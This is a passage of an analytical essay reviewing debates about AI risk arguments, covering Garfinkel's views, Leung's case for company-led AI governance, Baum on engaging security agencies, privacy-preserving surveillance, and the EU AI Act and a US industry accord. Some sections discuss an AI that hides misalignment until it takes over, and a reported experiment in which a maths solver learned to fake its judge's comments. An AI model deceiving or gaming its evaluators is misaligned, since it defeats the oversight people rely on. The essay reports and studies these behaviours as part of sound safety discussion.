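One commenter objected to the comparison with 1780, arguing that the steam engine never threatened to kill everyone, whereas an AI accident might, and that safety research could make this less likely. If that is right, step 4 is true and the comparison with the Englishman is irrelevant. But the commenter was assuming that AI might cause such an accident, which is what Garfinkel was questioning. Another commenter gave a better answer to the historical comparison. A triangular wheel was never going to catch on, but many different kinds of AI might become powerful, and switching may be hard once people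 have built on one kind, so early choices could matter. This supports the idea that the outcome isn't fixed, though it doesn't show that the effects would last or that anyone could foresee them.

The longest exchange was about the paperclip factory. A commenter thought Garfinkel had mistaken an illustration for a prediction. In the original texts, the AI becomes superintelligent by improving itself, so it is already pursuing goals as it becomes more capable. The commenter also argued that a catastrophe is possible whether the goal comes before or after the capability. Another participant replied that the order does matter, since pessimists had said human values would be hard to convey because they are complex, but more capable systems are better at learning complex things. The reply was that the danger comes from an AI having any goals that conflict with human ones, even if it understands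 people perfectly. The other participant wondered if that was justification drift.

On LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers interested in AI risk, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* agreed with much of the talk and also complained that "We have no good critics." It argued that a takeover doesn't require a sudden leap, because an AI could improve gradually in confinement and already be superintelligent when it escaped. It also disputed Garfinkel's caution about the far future, arguing that the stakes are so large that acting on a best guess is often worthwhile even if we are very unsure which way our actions will push it. This seems right as far as it goes, but it raises Karnofsky's problem again. If large enough stakes make up for any amount of uncertainty, the same reasoning supports almost any project with a story about how it affects the far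 future.

The comments there suggest that the shortage of critics had causes on both sides. One person who had written sceptically about AI risk was frustrated that he got so little criticism in return. Another asked if the lack of informed critics should count as evidence that the worry was justified. It would if many qualified people had looked for flaws, as they have with arithmetic, but few had looked closely at AI risk.

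### Garfinkel's later views

In July 2020, 80,000 Hours released an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), which it had begun recording nine months earlier. Garfinkel then took questions on the Forum in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), where he wrote that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. He put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at 0.1 to 1%. A reader who collected such estimates said his was the second lowest. The philosopher Toby Ord's was about 10%. Garfinkel still thought his figure was more than high enough to justify a lot of work.

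Garfinkel said that for a disaster to happen, developers would have to use training methods that looked promising but produced systems willing to kill everyone, and they would have to miss the problem until they had built such a system. He thought both were unlikely. If progress was gradual, there would be countless training runs over many years, and if a method tended to produce deceptive systems, he expected people to see failed or minor deceptions first. One questioner had objected that an AI might look aligned while it was weaker than people and reveal the flaw only after it had taken over, in circumstances that no training could reproduce. Garfinkel's answer depended heavily on gradual progress, and he accepted that the risk would be higher without it.

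He had also become more open to the possibility of lock-in. He argued that people before the rise of farming couldn't steer it because many groups were competing. Any group that refused a useful innovation risked domination by those that adopted it, so farming spread even where people preferred hunting and gathering. Any values a group did establish would also drift over time. AI might remove both obstacles if one political community became much more powerful than the rest and machines kept its values stable after people had stepped back. This version of step 4 is more specific than anything in the 2018 talk, but it requires an unusual concentration of power.

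Garfinkel was unsure what had gone wrong in the community's reasoning. He remembered many longtermists expecting powerful AI so soon that they questioned whether it was worth starting a doctorate in machine learning. Another researcher remembered the period differently and thought views had shifted more because newcomers joined than because people changed their minds. Garfinkel added that the community might have put about the right amount of effort into AI anyway, since so few people had been working on it.

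### The doubts in the light of 2025 and 2026

The doubts about accidents have changed most, partly because of a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which a maths solver learned to fake the judge's comments. Feedback shaped the solver as it learned, the process Garfinkel had described as normal, and it still learned to do something its designers didn't want. This happened without a sudden leap, and without anyone giving a simple goal to a finished superintelligence. It is no longer reasonable to say that the concern rests on toy thought experiments.

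The result also fits what he expected in 2020. The cheating appeared early, in a setting where it did no harm, and the researchers found a way to prevent it. This is only weak reassurance, because people can only publish examples of problems they noticed. A system that solves maths problems also can't show what a much more powerful one would do once nobody could correct it, so the step from cheating on maths to a permanent catastrophe is still an extrapolation.

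His point about preferences has held up fairly well. Language models have learned a great deal about what people mean and value without anyone writing it down for them. Four years later, a commenter on the Forum thread noted that Anthropic was training its chatbot by having it rewrite its own answers to be more ethical. But the people who said that misunderstanding was never the main danger also look right. If training rewards a system for fooling its judges, understanding them better may only make it better at fooling them.

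AI capabilities have grown quickly, and language models can now take the debating roles for which Askell needed people in 2018. This progress makes it harder to treat the important decisions as remote. It isn't evidence of a leap by a single system, since the debate researchers could choose between capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Faster progress also doesn't give people more influence over the outcome, just as the Englishman of 1780 wouldn't have gained any control over industrialisation by learning that it would arrive sooner.

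The experiments provide little evidence about the other two routes. The misleading AI advisers in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment are a reason to worry about public debate, but we can learn almost nothing from them about war between great powers. No test of a model can show that a decision about AI made this decade will still matter in several centuries.

That leaves the comparison with other causes in step 5. Garfinkel favoured AI partly because so few people worked on it, but his figure of fewer than a hundred is certainly out of date. The case that accidents are a real problem is stronger than it was in 2018, but one more researcher or dollar probably makes less difference. Deciding whether AI should still come before pandemics, for example, would require a table like the one Karnofsky described in San Francisco, showing what the same money would buy in each cause. He said then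 that filling it in involved a lot of guesswork.

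## Governance: companies, governments and surveillance

In London, Garfinkel was reluctant to recommend AI policies to governments. Jade Leung, who also worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought governments were the wrong place to start. Leung (2019) argued in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* that the companies building AI should go first and that others would follow.

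Leung almost certainly gave this talk in London too. She began it by setting the scene in 2018, and the host of the question session mentioned that she had last spoken at EA Global "just a few months ago". Only the October conference in London fits both remarks. *Governing AI*, an August article for the Future of Life Institute (Creighton, 2018), described a recent talk by Leung about private firms at EA Global San Francisco, which was held in June. She apparently gave two talks on companies that year, and the transcript from April 2019 records the later one.

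### Leung's case for companies

Leung defined global governance as the norms, processes and institutions that steer people and organisations towards solving a collective action problem. In such a problem, each party gains by acting alone, though all would do better by cooperating. Safety testing is an obvious example for AI, though Leung didn't work through one. A lab that cuts its testing short can release its product sooner. If every lab does this, no lab gains a lead and all the products are less safe.

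The aim was to develop AI that is robust, safe and beneficial, though she admitted that nobody knew how safe it needed to be or who should get the benefits. Until people had worked this out, she wanted to avoid setting rigid rules and to include enough perspectives in the discussion.

Leung thought states were badly equipped to lead on a technology like AI, though she accepted that they seem the natural leaders because they have political legitimacy, can pass laws and have a duty to provide public goods. The problem is international, and states have little authority outside their own borders. Laws are written as if a technology were fixed, so they go out of date when it changes quickly. Officials also lack the expertise to judge where an uncertain technology is heading, so they either restrict it out of fear or do too little too late.

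She thought AI companies were better placed. Most of the major breakthroughs had come from their labs or from labs with close ties to industry, so their staff would be the first to see where the technology was going. Large companies were also used to dealing with local, national and international rules.

Leung pointed out that companies had governed themselves before. Firms that make DNA to order began screening orders for malicious uses, and a couple of years later this became US policy. IBM and another firm, apparently RSA Security, developed strong encryption that became an American standard and then spread worldwide. Companies had also started or sponsored schemes for disclosing climate risks and carbon footprints.

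These examples are weaker than they sound. The 2010 US policy on DNA screening was voluntary guidance, so a company could still decline to screen. IBM's cipher became a standard after a government bureau asked for proposals, and the National Security Agency influenced its design. Companies can disclose their emissions without cutting them. Companies can clearly work out good technical practices before legislators do, but solving a collective action problem also requires getting rivals to follow those practices, and the examples offer little evidence that companies can do that.

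### Whether profit leads to the public good

Leung assumed that companies pursue profit and argued that this could still lead them to act for the public good. Badly designed regulation is expensive, as biotechnology firms had learned from product bans and export controls, so companies have reason to fix the harms that would otherwise provoke it. Companies also lose customers and employees when they offend public opinion, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft had responded to a recent backlash over their uses of AI. Finally, companies need working markets and stable societies, so a far-sighted one would want to prevent a catastrophe.

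This is the weakest step in her argument, because in a collective action problem a bad outcome can happen even when everyone wants to avoid it. Suppose racing ahead earns a company a large profit and slightly raises a risk that the whole world shares. The company keeps the profit but bears only a tiny part of the expected harm, so if it cares only about profit, it will race.

The threat of regulation is a better incentive, but it is in tension with her claim that states are slow and poorly informed. She could reply that clumsy regulators are especially worth avoiding. But that gives companies a reason to keep regulators away by the cheapest means, which may be lobbying rather than safety.

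Leung thought public opinion was the more important influence in the case of AI, but she acknowledged its limits when the audience questioned her. The host noted that Google had said it wouldn't sell AI to the government while Microsoft had said it would. Leung answered that some companies are sensitive to what the public thinks, while others take defence contracts without attracting attention and "can get away with it". Another questioner asked why anyone should trust companies with bigger problems when they hadn't fixed biased algorithms. Leung suggested that they hadn't faced enough pressure, partly because researchers still disagreed about how to define and measure fairness. This lack of pressure is probably worse for catastrophic risks, since customers can't easily punish a company for a disaster that hasn't happened.

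She found it hardest to answer someone who worried that AI labs aren't democratic. She first replied that it might be worth giving up some democracy for speed and better-designed rules. She added that only a handful of labs were critically important, so people could try to win over individual founders, some of whom had been consistent in public about their views. But she had no solution if they later went the wrong way.

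Leung wanted governance to be led by companies but "publicly accountable". She never claimed that companies would be enough. They can't pass laws, and she thought that independent organisations were often needed to monitor them. Her position is easier to defend than the talk's title, but it requires someone with the power to hold companies to account, most obviously the state.

### Security agencies and the UN

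At the San Francisco conference, Leung debated the role of states with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. In their workshop, *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*, they took up two motions. The first was that people working on AI strategy should actively engage with the US national security and defence agencies, and the second was that it is useful to engage with international bodies such as the UN.

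Baum favoured talking to the security agencies, despite the usual worry that officials who are told AI could take over the world and kill everyone will hear only that it could take over the world. He said they had already heard the idea, which had been in the news for years, and most of them thought it unlikely or too distant to matter. He therefore talked to them about AI that acts unpredictably and causes unintended harm, which is also a concern with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. Nuclear weapons were a good way to introduce the subject, because people who work on them are used to thinking about rare disasters. He mentioned a planned US stealth bomber that could fly without a crew, though he expected the military to keep a person on board for nuclear missions.

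Leung didn't oppose all contact, but she could see many ways it could do harm for every case where it would be useful. She thought the agencies were more capable of building or taking control of advanced AI than people assumed. She also knew of many cases where they had looked for a military advantage, but no good precedent for them taking in a warning about long-term risk. An audience member with friends at think tanks that advised the military said some officials were thoughtful and others narrow-minded. Leung doubted that outsiders could reliably tell them apart, or that a warning passed up the hierarchy would lead to useful action.

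Baum agreed that caution was necessary, but he thought the way to learn whom to trust was to spend time with these people. His approach is probably safe, since it's hard to do much damage by telling officials to avoid unintended harm, but it's less clear how much good it does. When Leung asked how it would reduce the risk, Baum described the idea that AI might not do what people want as a "good starting point".

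Leung and Baum were closer on the UN. Leung had studied global governance, a field she described as very optimistic about such bodies, but she became pessimistic about them. They are very slow and built around states as the main actors, whereas she thought that large firms and the military parts of governments mattered most for AI. She made an exception for technical standards, but otherwise preferred agreements between small groups. Baum conceded most of this, since consensus among about 200 countries is rare, but he argued that the UN can at least bring rivals together to talk, and that informal norms can grow out of such talks without anyone to enforce them.

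Leung asked for an example of such a conversation changing what states did. Baum couldn't think of one, but an audience member suggested the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut emissions of ozone-destroying gases. Leung replied that states had little to lose by giving up those gases. She contrasted it with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which called for something similar where states had strong economic reasons to refuse, and which achieved far less. She thought AI was an even harder case than Kyoto, because it has so many profitable uses and some people don't think it needs restraining at all.

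Baum thought this depended on which AI a treaty would restrict. He considered a ban on all AI hopeless and undesirable, but thought a ban on the kinds that could cause a catastrophe might be possible if they were a distinct branch of research. Leung doubted that anyone could separate those kinds from the rest. This was the most important disagreement of the workshop, and Baum rightly noted that it was more a question for computer scientists than for diplomats.

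An AI researcher in the audience gave the best evidence that governments already affected AI work. Old agreements to restrict encryption exports prevented colleagues in India from seeing some of the code the researcher worked on, even though many countries had never joined the agreements.

Baum gave his own talk in San Francisco, *Reconciling international security* (2018), about why outsiders fail to persuade security officials. He blamed what intelligence analysts call mirror imaging, which means assuming that other people think as you do. In the 1980s, Carl Sagan and colleagues argued that nuclear arsenals should be too small to cause a nuclear winter. Officials replied that the prospect of one only strengthened deterrence, and policy didn't change. Baum had made a similar mistake when he published research that considered biological weapons as a partial substitute for nuclear ones. He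 hadn't foreseen how angrily people who reject biological weapons outright would react. He expected governments to pay more attention to AI, and advised people to learn how officials think before trying to influence them.

### Surveillance without giving up privacy

The workshop also touched on how to monitor an agreement when the evidence is secret. Baum said this was difficult because companies whose equipment could make either vaccines or biological weapons don't want inspectors to see their trade secrets. Garfinkel offered part of a solution in his San Francisco talk, *The future of surveillance* (2018).

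Phones, cameras and websites were collecting more data about people every year, but Garfinkel thought the growing ability to use the data probably mattered more. Software can pick individuals out of many records and act on the results. In some Chinese provinces, for example, facial recognition cameras identified jaywalkers and fined them automatically. He feared that in a few decades governments could use such tools to shape people's behaviour much more strongly, for instance by tying jobs, travel and schooling to a score. Countries might become more authoritarian, or their political institutions might work less well.

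He also feared that surveillance could be too weak. If anyone could make a nuclear weapon from household materials, somebody would almost certainly use one, and only very pervasive surveillance could prevent it. He didn't know if any future technology would be like this, but suggested that synthetic biology might let small groups design pathogens that could harm very large numbers of people.

Reducing one of these dangers need not make the other worse, though people usually assume it does. A police officer checking a bag for a bomb can either search it and see everything inside or leave it alone and learn nothing. An officer with a sniffer dog opens the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog is perfectly accurate, the officer learns whether there is a bomb and nothing else about an innocent owner, who can also see that the officer used a dog.

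Garfinkel thought that automation could do the same for data. Software can examine records in place of people and blur faces in police video. Auditors can inspect its code and measure how often it is wrong, which is hard to do for an individual officer's suspicions. Software also lacks the personal motives that led National Security Agency staff to spy on former partners, which happened often enough to have a nickname, "LoveInt".

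His most interesting examples came from cryptography. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing each other the data. In a simple case, three companies want to know their total losses. Each splits its own figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each company then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total losses, but no company has seen another's figure.

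More elaborate methods can search records. If someone robs three banks, the police may want to know whose phone was near all of them. They have traditionally collected the records of tens of thousands of people from nearby phone masts and looked for names that appear near all three banks. Garfinkel cited a method from 2014 that gives them only those names, perhaps one or two. He believed the Estonian government had used a similar method to find mismatches between companies' tax records without seeing the records.

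He also described zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything more. An agency could use them to prove that it was still following a procedure the public had approved, and that the procedure met a formal standard of fairness, without publishing details that criminals could exploit. Similar tools might let inspectors check compliance with an arms treaty without learning how the weapons work.

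These methods limit what officials see, but somebody still has to decide what officials may search for. The same search that finds phones near three robberies could find phones near three protests. Phone companies still hold everyone's records, so a government that wanted to drop the safeguards could demand the records directly. Garfinkel's tools would do the most good where courts and legislatures already restrain the police. In an authoritarian state, they might only make surveillance more efficient. The tools look more promising for treaties, because each side can refuse to sign until it is satisfied with the method.

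### What governments and companies have done since

Some readers of Leung's talk on the Forum rejected her view of regulation. One argued that governments can set broad principles and leave the details to experts, or let companies choose their own methods if they can show they have taken suitable precautions. This weakens her point that laws go out of date.

Around 2021, another commenter asked whether people at GovAI, the Oxford programme where Leung had worked, still agreed with her. A researcher there replied that AI had become much more prominent in politics and that people now had a better idea of which policies made sense. Both changes made him less inclined to accept that states were ill-equipped and companies better placed. He thought companies might be best at developing technical standards but not, for example, at deciding competition law. He agreed that companies had incentives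 to act for the public good, but wasn't sure these outweighed their other incentives.

He also mentioned a European Commission proposal that became the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can fine developers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

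The Act's history partly supports Leung's complaint about pace. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and legislators had to add the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, partly because technical standards weren't ready. But the Act also covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, so the mismatch between national laws and global companies is smaller than Leung suggested. Companies contributed to a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, much as she would have recommended. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the Act.

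The Act also provides one answer to Leung and Baum's question about which AI to restrict. It presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is based on scale, so it doesn't resolve Leung's doubt about separating good uses from bad ones.

The United States has taken a path closer to Leung's. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), each company has agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal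 controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

The companies' motives look much like those Leung described. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was also considering making the commitments binding, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence. As Leung predicted, companies that expect regulation and worry about public opinion have agreed to more oversight.

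It is harder to say that they led. The September accord had no deadlines, and the companies agreed to deadlines only after meeting the government's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories, a gap Leung acknowledged when she said that some companies can get away with not caring. Public opinion may not favour her approach either. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of US adults wanted strong rules on AI development rather than industry "self-regulation".

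Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Leung and Baum had debated whether to approach national security officials about AI, and such officials now negotiate directly with the companies. The promised controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. That aim is close to the message about unintended harm that Baum thought officials would accept. This is some evidence against Leung's fear that officials would see only a military advantage, though a public accord reveals little about how the same agencies want to use AI in secret.
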